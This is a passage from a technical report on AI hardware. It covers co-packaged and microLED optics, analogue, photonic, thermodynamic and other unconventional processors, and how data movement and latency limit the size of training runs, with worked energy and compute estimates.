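Some engineers would give up part of the energy saving to keep optics easy to replace. Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the network company Arista, has long objected that CPO forces customers to use one type of optics for every port and makes repairs slow, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). He and three co-authors propose a denser, liquid-cooled pluggable module in Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026). It would fit up to four times as much bandwidth into a front panel, though the electrical signal would still have to travel from the chip to the panel. Near-packaged optics shorten that path and keep the optical engine replaceable. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*, reported that analysts expect them to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

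A more radical option is to send data through hundreds of slow channels instead of a few fast ones. Slow signals need little or no correction, so the electronics can be much simpler. Copper can't do this well, because so many tightly packed wires would interfere with each other. *Mosaic* (Benyahya, Gomez Diaz and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's MOSAIC system, which uses microLEDs, tiny lamps developed for displays. A grid of 20 by 20 microLEDs fits on one square millimetre and carries 800 gigabits per second, with each microLED carrying 2. The light travels up to 50 metres through a bundle of thousands of glass cores, originally developed for medical endoscopes. Spare channels can take over when others fail.

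Microsoft estimates that MOSAIC uses up to 68% less power than ordinary optical cables and fails up to 100 times less often. Microsoft plans to sell the cables by late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027*. Kohli and Teissier put total energy use, including the electrical interface, at 6.6 to 7 picojoules per bit, which is about half as much as a pluggable module uses but more than passive copper.

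They prefer arrays of VCSELs, small lasers that switch on and off directly and so need no modulator. They estimate that a complete link running each laser at 32 gigabits per second could use 0.75 picojoules per bit. The best measurement they cite is 0.9 picojoules per bit at 108 gigabits per second, but it covers only the optical engine. They expect a complete link at that speed to use about 2 picojoules per bit. Coherent, which sells VCSELs, uses their paper to promote the technology.

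## The view that AI needs a different kind of processor

Some researchers and companies want to replace the digital arithmetic inside accelerators, which faster memory and optical links would leave unchanged. They argue that neural networks tolerate small errors, while digital chips use energy to prevent them. A circuit that computes directly through its physical behavior might therefore need far less energy.

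### Why exactness costs energy

Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, make the general case for a different kind of processor. They work at Normal Computing, a company that designs physics-based chips, at ARIA, a British government research funder, and at several universities. They point out that engineers design digital circuits to behave more simply than real components do. A logic gate should retain no trace of earlier inputs, pass signals in one direction, give the same output for the same inputs and stay synchronized with a central clock. Real components have memory, feedback and noise, and suppressing these takes time, energy and extra parts. A multiplication needs tens to hundreds of transistors in a conventional chip, but may need only a handful of components in a circuit that computes directly with their physical properties.

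Neural networks suit analog circuits because the networks can work with very low-precision numbers, and developers add noise during training to make them more robust. A few operations, mainly matrix multiplication, make up most of the computation, so a chip that does only those can still be useful.

Aifer and colleagues add that simulating the changing voltages in a single logic gate can take millions of floating-point operations, although the gate needs only one clock cycle. They concede that a process can require a lot of computation to simulate without being useful. The hard part is finding a physical process that matches a calculation somebody wants.

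Supporters disagree about whether AI models should change along with the processor. Most makers of photonic and analogue in-memory chips want to run the matrix multiplications of existing models. Unconventional AI, a start-up founded by Naveen Rao, formerly head of AI at Databricks, thinks the models should change too. It argues that researchers use matrix multiplication because existing chips do it well, and that chip makers optimize their chips for it because researchers use it.

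### Analogue in-memory computing

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily the cell lets current through. The cells sit where the rows and columns of a wire grid cross. As *ROMER* (2026) describes, the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on its wire.

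Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, which the chip represents as 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the chip represents each unit of weight as 10 microsiemens of conductance.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 microsiemens gives 2 microamps | 20 microsiemens gives 4 microamps |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 microsiemens gives 3 microamps | 40 microsiemens gives 4 microamps |
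| Total on the column wire | 5 microamps | 8 microamps |

The totals match the arithmetic, since 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 and 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. All four multiplications and both additions happen at once, and the weights don't move. This would remove much of the memory problem in decode.

The rest of the system stays digital. A digital-to-analogue converter produces each input voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures each output current. Digital circuits usually perform the steps between matrix multiplications, such as applying the activation functions that determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds.

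The stored weights are also imprecise. The company Mythic uses flash cells that each hold one of 256 levels, according to *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025), but a cell rarely ends up at exactly the intended level. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies these programming errors and rounding in the converters as the main sources of noise. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, add that conductances can drift over time and that every chip has different flaws. An operator therefore has to fine-tune the model for each chip instead of copying one set of weights onto thousands of them, as is possible with GPUs.

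The chip also needs a cell for every weight. If the model doesn't fit, the chip has to rewrite cells as it runs, which is slow, takes a lot of energy and wears out the cells. The KV cache causes the same problem because it grows with every token. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a model with 65 billion weights would write 143 terabytes of cache in five years at 3 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same model would wear out a flash drive rated for 750 terabytes of writes in about four weeks.

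### Photonic processors

Photonic processors multiply with light. In one kind, each input sets the brightness of a beam, and each weight sets how much of the beam a pixel lets through. A beam of brightness 6 has brightness 3 after it passes through a half-transparent pixel. A detector adds up the products by collecting the light from many pixels. Brightness can't be negative, so the processor has to handle the positive and negative parts of the inputs and weights separately, which can turn one matrix multiplication into four.

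Another kind uses interference. A beam splitter mixes two light waves, which reinforce each other when in step and cancel when out of step. The chip controls how much light leaves through each exit by slightly delaying one wave. A mesh of such splitters, with some way to dim the light, can multiply a set of inputs by any matrix. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that works this way.

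Light can carry much more data per second than an electrical signal, many wavelengths can share one path, and more than a million beams can run side by side. Sending copies of one input to thousands of weights also takes almost no extra energy, whereas a digital chip has to charge a wire each time it sends a copy. *The physics of optical computing* (2023) explains that the advantage of optical computing comes from these properties rather than from the speed of light.

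Light is much worse at activation functions, because light waves normally pass through each other without any effect. Most designs convert the signal to electronic form and compute these functions digitally. The MIT chip avoids this by diverting a little of the light to photodiodes, whose current controls the optical circuit. Storage is harder still, and Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell note in *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (2023) that researchers have built optical memories of only a few bytes, so the data have to stay in electronic memory. Lightmatter says in *A New Kind of Computer* that it also had to stabilize each of the roughly one million optical components in its processor against disturbances such as temperature changes.

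Optical computing needs more light for higher precision because photons arrive at random. If a detector receives 10,000 photons on average, a given count will typically be off by the square root of that number, 100, which is an error of 1%. Halving the error adds one bit of precision but takes four times as many photons. Still, 10,000 infrared photons carry only about 1.5 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), and a sum of 10,000 products can share them. This sharing explains the result in the title of *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021). The electronics around the optical part use far more energy than the light.

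### Why converters favour large matrices

Analogue-to-digital converters are usually the largest overhead in analogue in-memory designs, according to *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (2024). Designers usually reduce this overhead by using larger matrices. Multiplying *n* inputs by an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes *n*² multiplications but only *n* conversions for the inputs and *n* for the outputs, which is *n*/2 multiplications per conversion.

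*Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) estimates the energy use of a hypothetical photonic processor with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs. It assumes that converting and accessing data takes about 1 picojoule per bit, so one input and one output together take about 12 picojoules. If that energy is spread over *n* multiplications, each takes about 12/*n* picojoules.

| Matrix size (*n*) | Conversions | Multiplications | Conversion and data access, femtojoules per multiplication |
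|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 million | 12 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 100 million | 1.2 |

According to Dally's figures, an Nvidia B200 at full speed uses about 240 femtojoules to multiply two 4-bit numbers and add the result to a sum. On the same assumptions, the photonic processor would use 25 times as much energy as the digital chip in the two-by-two example. The two would use the same amount at a matrix size of 50, and at 10,000 the photonic processor would use 1/200 as much.

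Other parts of the energy used per multiplication don't shrink as the matrix grows. Anderson and colleagues assume that holding each weight in place takes 5.6 microwatts. At ten billion matrix multiplications per second, this adds 0.56 femtojoules per multiplication and reduces the advantage from 200 to about 135 times. At one billion per second, it adds 5.6 femtojoules and reduces the advantage to 35 times. The processor must therefore run very fast, but at ten billion per second its inputs alone would require 62 terabytes per second, eight times the memory bandwidth of a B300. Anderson and colleagues assume that the inputs come from SRAM. They call it an open challenge to build a system that is at once fast, large and efficient.

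Keeping a whole modern model in place would also take a lot of power. At 5.6 microwatts per weight, the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 would need 5.6 megawatts, as much as nearly fifty of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Yet each token uses only 3% of the weights. Flash and similar cells hold weights without power, which is a large advantage of analogue in-memory chips.

The argument for large matrices also depends on the outputs not needing more bits as the matrix grows. The product of two 4-bit numbers can be as large as 225, so a sum of 1,024 such products can reach 230,400. Distinguishing all possible totals takes 18 bits, and doubling the number of products adds another. *Mirage* (2023) estimates that each extra bit roughly quadruples the energy of an analogue-to-digital conversion. Doubling the matrix size would then halve the number of conversions per multiplication but quadruple the energy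 of each output conversion, so the total conversion energy per multiplication would rise. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) notes that designers who insisted on full precision had to use smaller arrays or fewer bits per weight.

Large matrices therefore save energy only if the model still works without the lowest bits of each total. Anderson and colleagues found in simulations that it does, and that wider models needed no more light per output than narrow ones. But the widest model they simulated had a width of 1,536, so the case for a width of 10,000 is an extrapolation.

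### Low precision and the work left over

Raising precision from 4 to 8 bits quadruples the energy needed for a digital multiplication. In an analogue circuit limited by random noise, each added bit quadruples the energy, so the same increase in precision takes 256 times as much. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) therefore attributes large advantages to analogue computing only at low precision. A chip can reduce the error by repeating a calculation and averaging the results, but halving the error takes four repetitions.

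The move to 4-bit numbers in digital AI has therefore strengthened the case for analogue chips. Lightmatter gets more out of the available precision by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor, much as Nvidia does, and by amplifying the analogue signal before conversion so that small differences survive. The amplification can push the largest values out of range.

At any precision, the saving depends on how much of the work the new processor can do. Aifer and colleagues apply Amdahl's law to find the limit. If the processor did a fraction *x* of the work using no time or energy, the total improvement would be at most a factor of 1/(1 − *x*), which is 10 when *x* is 90%.

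Attention is poorly suited to analogue processors because it multiplies two sets of newly computed data, so there are no fixed weights to keep in place on the chip. Anderson and colleagues expected attention's share of the computation to shrink as models grew, but longer texts increase it. In Epoch AI's example of Kimi K2.6, attention takes just over half of the operations per token. Even if an analogue processor did all the rest, the number of digital operations would fall by less than half.

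### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic chips use random noise as part of the calculation. The company Extropic plans to build them from p-bits, circuits that flip randomly between +1 and −1. A p-bit's neighbours push it towards one value or the other, and the strength of each push is programmable. If the total push is *x*, the p-bit becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). That probability is 50% with no push, 88% when *x* is 1 and 12% when *x* is −1.

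The chip repeatedly updates half of the p-bits, then the other half. Over time, each pattern of p-bits appears with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*), where *E*, called the energy, is lower for patterns that fit the pushes better. Training adjusts the strengths until the likely patterns resemble real data. A user can then fix some of the p-bits as an input, let the others fluctuate and read the result. The chip efficiently draws random samples from a complicated distribution. Training, and any neural network that works alongside the p-bits, can remain digital.

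*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026) describes Extropic's planned Z1 chip, which would have about 250,000 p-bits, each with 16 neighbours. Updating them all once would take an estimated 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, or 1.2 femtojoules per p-bit, whereas a B200 uses 240 femtojoules for a single multiplication and addition.

Normal Computing uses continuously varying voltages instead. Such a voltage behaves like a weight on a spring that the surrounding heat keeps jostling. The variance of the weight's movement is proportional to 1 divided by the spring's stiffness, so measuring the variance performs a division. When many voltages are coupled, the way they fluctuate together gives the inverse of an *n* × *n* matrix, which takes a digital chip on the order of *n*³ operations by standard methods. But each extra bit of precision requires four times as many measurements.

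Precision matters less when the goal is a single random sample, as in image generation. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step, and *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes a physical system that does this through its own noisy motion. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) suggests running the neural network on a GPU and drawing the samples with p-bits. Conventional language models would benefit less, because they draw only one random sample per token, after billions of multiplications.

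Unconventional AI works with oscillators, circuits that swing back and forth and pull their neighbours into or out of step. Its *Un-0* simulates these oscillators in software. It starts them in a random pattern, lets them settle and uses a neural network to decode the final pattern into an image. According to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model*, the results are comparable to those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. But the released versions make images only 32 or 64 pixels wide, so the comparison doesn't cover the detailed pictures that people use Stable Diffusion for.

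In a similar design, the decoder would use most of the energy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, projected from circuit simulations that the physical part would use 0.11 microjoules per image. Adding a decoder on a special-purpose accelerator brought the projected total to 5.9 microjoules. The physical part accounts for only 2% of that, so making it more efficient would save almost no energy.

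### Superconducting, reversible and neuromorphic designs

Superconducting chips carry current without resistance, so switching and sending signals take very little energy. Most designs are digital, so they need more switches for higher precision, as ordinary chips do. Superconducting chips have to stay within a few degrees of absolute zero, and removing each watt of heat takes hundreds of watts of electricity. Dense superconducting memory is also hard to make, so a large model's weights would probably have to stay in ordinary memory outside the cold chip.

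Reversible computing also keeps digital logic and the overhead of its precision, but avoids erasing information, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it. An ordinary gate turns two input bits into one output bit and loses the rest, while a reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. But today's chips use so much more energy than the Landauer limit requires that the heat from erasure is a negligible part of the total. Recovering the electric charge that ordinary circuits throw away at each switch is a nearer prospect. This works best when the circuit switches slowly, so a data centre would need more chips for the same output.

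Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, which send short pulses only when their combined input passes a threshold. A neuron uses little energy when it isn't firing, so these chips save a lot of energy when few neurons are active. They have less work to skip in large language models, which multiply large blocks of mostly non-zero numbers. If a chip represents a number by counting pulses, each extra bit of precision also doubles the maximum number of pulses. *More than MACs* (2025) suggests a more limited role for such circuits in language models, performing the activation and normalization steps that other analogue designs leave to digital logic.

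### Better transistors for the same logic

Some researchers would keep digital logic and change only the transistor's material. Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide that carry current very well. Two-dimensional materials, such as molybdenum disulphide, form sheets a few atoms thick, so a very short transistor made from them is easier to switch off completely. A chip made from either could run existing software at any precision and would need no converters.

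The possible gain is smaller. Lightmatter puts it at about 2 times for carbon nanotubes, because wires use roughly half the energy of computation and the new material doesn't change them. Lightmatter has an interest in a low figure, and its estimate leaves out the energy the wires would save if better transistors worked at a lower voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the wires' consumption. But the leakage that kept silicon chips from using lower voltages comes from heat, so it also affects conventional transistors made of other materials.

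Non-digital designs can also use new materials. The University of Ottawa's *Building brain-inspired semiconductor chips for smarter, greener data centres* describes a review of materials for artificial neurons, which would replace both silicon and digital logic.

### What the developers claim

The largest claims for these processors rest on models, simulations or company targets:

| Group | Approach | Claim | Basis |
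|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, at Cornell and NTT Research | Photonic | 100 times less energy for the largest models of 2023, and over 8,000 times less for far larger ones | Model of a hypothetical system, informed by small experiments |
| Extropic | p-bits | 10,000 to 1 million times less energy than GPUs on some tasks | Simulation |
| Normal Computing | Thermodynamic | 1,000 times better energy efficiency | Target for future chips |
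| Unconventional AI | Oscillators | 1,000 times better efficiency in five years | Company goal |
| EnCharge | Analogue in-memory | 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts | Product target |

Normal Computing has made a first chip, CN101, which worked when the company tested it in August 2025, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA says it remains unclear how far the approach can scale. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates an even larger advantage, of more than ten million times, but for what it calls a simple example.

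Anderson and colleagues also suggested that the photonic advantage could grow beyond 100,000 times with more efficient memory access, better converters and 4-bit numbers. Meech and colleagues replied that this would require converters that use 32 times less energy per bit than those in the original estimate. After comparing hundreds of published designs, they doubted that anyone could build such converters. They added that digital chips can also use fewer bits, and can do so more easily.

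*EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports a much more modest target for EnCharge's small plug-in card. The target works out at about 24 trillion operations per joule, roughly six times the B200's figure for 8-bit numbers if EnCharge counts the same kind of operation. Meech and colleagues argue that a new accelerator needs at least a tenfold improvement to succeed commercially, because designing one is slow, expensive and risky.

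Lightmatter has changed priorities. It presents its photonic processor as a look at the future and says the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips".

Most of these designs are for running trained models. Training changes the weights at every step, which wears out memory cells. The standard training method, backpropagation, also sends error signals back through the network, and Ulmann and colleagues explain that flaws in analogue circuits distort these signals. They describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation, which needs no separate error signals. The circuit settles once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to how the voltage across its cell differed between the two runs.

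Even if the new processors only serve models, they can still free digital chips for training. Serving takes 60% to 80% of large developers' computing, so moving all of it to the new processors would multiply the digital computing available for training and research by 2.5 to 5. Training compute has recently grown 5x a year, so this would supply at most one year's growth.

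## Does moving data limit the size of training runs?

Most past growth in training compute came from using more chips at once. People who expect growth to continue to 2030 assume that this will keep working with millions of chips. But the chips in a training run have to exchange data, and splitting the work among more of them reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than the amount of data that chip must exchange. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculated that, with the hardware of the time, three-month runs would start to leave chips idle at about 10²⁸ FLOP and become infeasible beyond about 10³¹ FLOP. Better links have since raised the point at which chips start to stand idle, perhaps a hundredfold.

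### What the chips have to send each other

Training processes text in batches. For each batch, the chips compute the gradient (how each weight should change) and update the weights. Developers can divide this work among the chips in four ways, and large runs combine them.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips, called a worker, its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The workers then add up their gradients. With *N* workers, computing the complete sum for each weight takes at least *N* − 1 messages, and sending it to the other workers takes another *N* − 1. Each worker therefore receives, on average, about two numbers per weight per batch, regardless of how much text it processed. Switches that add the gradients inside the network can halve this traffic.

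Suppose a model has a trillion weights, all used for every token, and each worker is a rack of 72 GB300 chips. To exchange 16-bit gradients, each rack must receive 4 terabytes per batch, which takes 0.56 seconds over its scale-out links. If 1,000 racks share a batch of 60 million tokens, each computes for about 2.5 seconds at 40% utilization, and most of the exchange can happen during that time. If 10,000 racks share the same batch, each computes for only 0.25 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.56 seconds.

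Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix between chips. Each chip computes only partial sums, so the chips have to exchange results at every layer, for every token. When each matrix is split by both rows and columns, using four times as many chips cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but only halves the data it receives. Tensor parallelism needs more bandwidth than other ways of dividing the work, so developers usually keep it within a scale-up group.

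Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Each chip passes only one short list of numbers per token to the next, but the later chips have to wait for the earlier ones. To keep them all busy, developers split the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, the idle share of the time is (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*). Eight stages are idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 10% with 64. However, with smaller microbatches, the chips use each weight fewer times per fetch from memory. A newer schedule avoids the idle time by postponing part of the gradient calculation, but it needs about twice the memory.

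Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and, at every layer, sends each token's activations to the chips that hold the experts it uses. If each token uses one expert, this adds little traffic, because the same transfer can also move the token to its next pipeline stage. Models that use several experts per token, such as DeepSeek-V3 with eight, have to send more data.

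Combining the methods reduces total traffic. A matrix multiplication is like a solid block whose three dimensions are the weight table's rows, its columns and the tokens. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume and the data movement to its surface. Smaller pieces have more surface relative to their volume, and among boxes of equal volume, cubes have the least surface. In a simplified case where only total network traffic matters, the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to double the number of workers, double the number of pipeline stages and split each table four times as finely.

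### The simplified network

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled a network made only of identical blocks, each with two large tables of weights. They left out the step in which attention compares tokens with each other, the conversion between words and numbers, and activation functions. The weight tables account for the great majority of the arithmetic in most training, though attention takes a larger share when texts are very long.

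Their program starts from an amount of training compute and calculates the model's size and shape. It then tries every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. It assumes about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found best for a given amount of compute. The batch is about 4 million tokens for a GPT-3-sized model and grows with the sixth root of training compute.

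The program also assumes that chips never fail and that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens. Real clusters will therefore probably do worse than the program predicts, if its assumptions about batch size and model shape hold. In 2026, The Information reported 11% utilization for xAI's GPUs, which shows how much computing a company can lose well before it reaches these limits.

### The latency wall

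Some steps of training have to happen in order. Each layer needs the previous layer's output, and each batch needs the weights that the previous batch produced. More chips can make each step shorter, but only down to a minimum delay. The run therefore takes at least:

minimum time = number of batches × minimum delay per batch

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured how long an Nvidia A100 takes for one matrix multiplication and found a floor of about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. They allowed about as much again for the network, or 9 microseconds in total. The largest possible run then follows in a few steps:

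1. Each block needs two multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back. With 100 blocks, that makes 400 per batch, which take 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion batches.
3. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per weight, it can have 440 trillion weights.
5. At six FLOP per weight per token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

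At this limit, most of the chips would be idle most of the time. Keeping every pipeline stage busy takes three times as long per batch, so the run has time for only a third of the tokens. That many tokens suits a model with a third of the weights, so the training compute falls to a ninth, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For the same reason, halving the delay or doubling the batch size would quadruple the largest possible run.

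### Where chips start to stand idle

Bandwidth limits training runs at much smaller sizes than latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph defined the limit of efficient training as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. They estimated this limit at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for servers with eight H100s each, joined by ordinary scale-out links. The limit was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its link bandwidth.

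They also calculated how far better hardware would move this point:

| Hardware | Ordinary models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers of eight H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Scale-up links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

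Faster links alone thus raise the limit to around 10³⁰ FLOP, where delays start to matter. Much larger runs also require shorter delays. A tenfold cut may be the most that technology like today's can achieve, because an exchange between chips would then take only several times as long as a single read from DRAM.

A run can exceed the efficient limit if the developer is willing to pay for chips that sit idle part of the time. While bandwidth is the constraint, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, using eight times as many chips halves utilization, so the run does four times as much useful work in the same time. Once the run reaches the latency wall, adding chips no longer increases the amount of useful work.

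Epoch AI considered a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. That is ten times the efficient limit for eight-chip servers, but within the limit for a cluster with scale-up links throughout. Cost could limit growth before communication does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### When training would reach these limits

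In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. That is 20 times the compute of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025), and growth of 5x a year from there would take 1.9 years, reaching 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027. It is 11 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra (9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, September 2026), and the same growth rate from there would reach it in early 2028. The second date is later because the record grew by less than 5x a year between the two models.

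| Training compute | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Date at 5x a year | Date at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 11 times | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,100 times | Around the start of 2031 | 2034 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 11,000 times | Mid-2032 | Late 2036 |

An undisclosed larger run would bring these dates forward, while leaving fine-tuning out of Astra's figure would push them back.

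### Larger scale-up groups

The limit of 10²⁸ FLOP applies to eight-chip servers. Leading developers are replacing these with 72-chip racks, and optical links could allow even larger groups of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the bandwidth limit treats each server as one large chip. Treating a rack of 72 GB300s the same way raises the result from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The increase is so large because the rack does about 23 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the server and can receive 18 times as much data from outside. A cluster therefore needs far fewer units, each doing more of the work, and the limit depends on the square of the improvement. The formula is accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, and it ignores delays, which also become a problem at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Even so, bandwidth within a data centre is unlikely to prevent a run of 10²⁸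 FLOP on current hardware.

### How large a batch can be

The estimates are even more sensitive to batch size. A gradient from a small batch is noisy, because it depends on which texts happen to be in it. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer updates, but the benefit tails off. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the improvement from one update is:

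improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update achieves half the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic per update but raises the improvement only to two thirds of the maximum.

The critical batch size seems to grow as models improve, since it takes more text to detect the smaller errors that remain. The sixth-root rule comes from this theory, but experiments at DeepSeek suggested that batches can grow with roughly the cube root of compute. Using the cube root raises the efficient limit for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. Many of the DeepSeek models were trained on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, so the result may not hold for models trained at that ratio.

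Later models have used larger batches than the sixth-root rule predicts. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of up to 63 million tokens, whereas the rule gives about 27 million for a mixture-of-experts model of that size. Meta used up to 16 million for Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the rule gives about 9 million. If those batches were still efficient, the latency wall is three to six times higher than the rule implies. These two examples suggest that batches can be somewhat larger at today's scale, but they don't show how fast batches can grow over the next four orders of magnitude.

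### Deeper models, more text and shorter runs

Training on more tokens per weight lowers the wall. Developers often use far more than 20, because smaller models are cheaper to serve. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on about 214 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the same number of batches is only enough to train a much smaller model, and the wall falls from 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training for two months instead of three would lower it further, by more than half.

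The number of layers matters as much as the batch size, but researchers know little about how the number of layers should grow. According to Epoch AI, experiments have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of quality, which suggests that large models could be shallower. GPT-6 Astra may have moved in the opposite direction. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as "lightly looped", meaning that data passes through some layers more than once. Each extra pass adds sequential steps without adding weights. If looping doubled the number of steps, it would cut the largest possible training run to a quarter.

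Epoch AI's own latency ceiling, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, assumes that batches grow with roughly the cube root of the number of weights, equivalent to the sixth-root rule for compute. With batches fixed at 60 million tokens, the speculated maximum for GPT-4, the range was 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. In one worked example with this fixed batch and a nine-month run, each layer requires eight multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes 13.7 microseconds, including the exchange between eight GPUs in a server, for a total of about 110 microseconds per layer. Rounding this up to 120 and letting the number of layers grow with the cube root of the number of weights gives a model with 700 trillion weights and a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

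Exchanges between servers take longer than exchanges within one, and the delay grows with the number of servers. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated a delay of 50 microseconds per multiplication, which lowered its estimate of the largest possible run to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger scale-up groups and more direct connections between servers would shorten this delay. Meta modified Nvidia's communication software for Llama 3.1 and says this can save tens of microseconds per exchange.

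The two calculations agree fairly well given how much their assumptions differ. Both place the latency wall far above the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP expected for 2030, so latency is unlikely to stop training runs from growing this decade unless developers make their models much deeper or train them on much more text per weight.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power at one site may have to split a run between several. Data parallelism suits a split run best, because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per batch. Distance adds little delay. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre joining data centres across the United States. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round it, and combining the gradients takes two trips. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

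Bandwidth between sites is the tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion weights, each exchange of 8-bit gradients takes about 5 seconds through a single switch that handles 51.2 terabits per second, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But a developer can install many switches and more fibre, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

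Google reportedly used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. These examples show that splitting a training run between sites or clusters works for flagship models. They are weaker evidence for training across a continent, because separate clusters can be close together and the companies have published little about how much utilization they lost.

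Sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches, and then all the sites combine their changes. If they do this every 500 batches, the 5-second exchange in Epoch AI's example averages 10 milliseconds per batch. In DeepMind's first experiments, eight workers matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but the models had at most 400 million weights. In later experiments at Google with models of several billion weights, splitting the training between several copies usually made the results slightly worse, though the difference shrank as the models grew.

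In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using GPUs on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training took roughly 16,000 times as much, so it is uncertain whether the method would maintain model quality at that scale. The method also doesn't change the latency wall within each site, because a token still has to pass through the layers in order.

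### When training consists of writing

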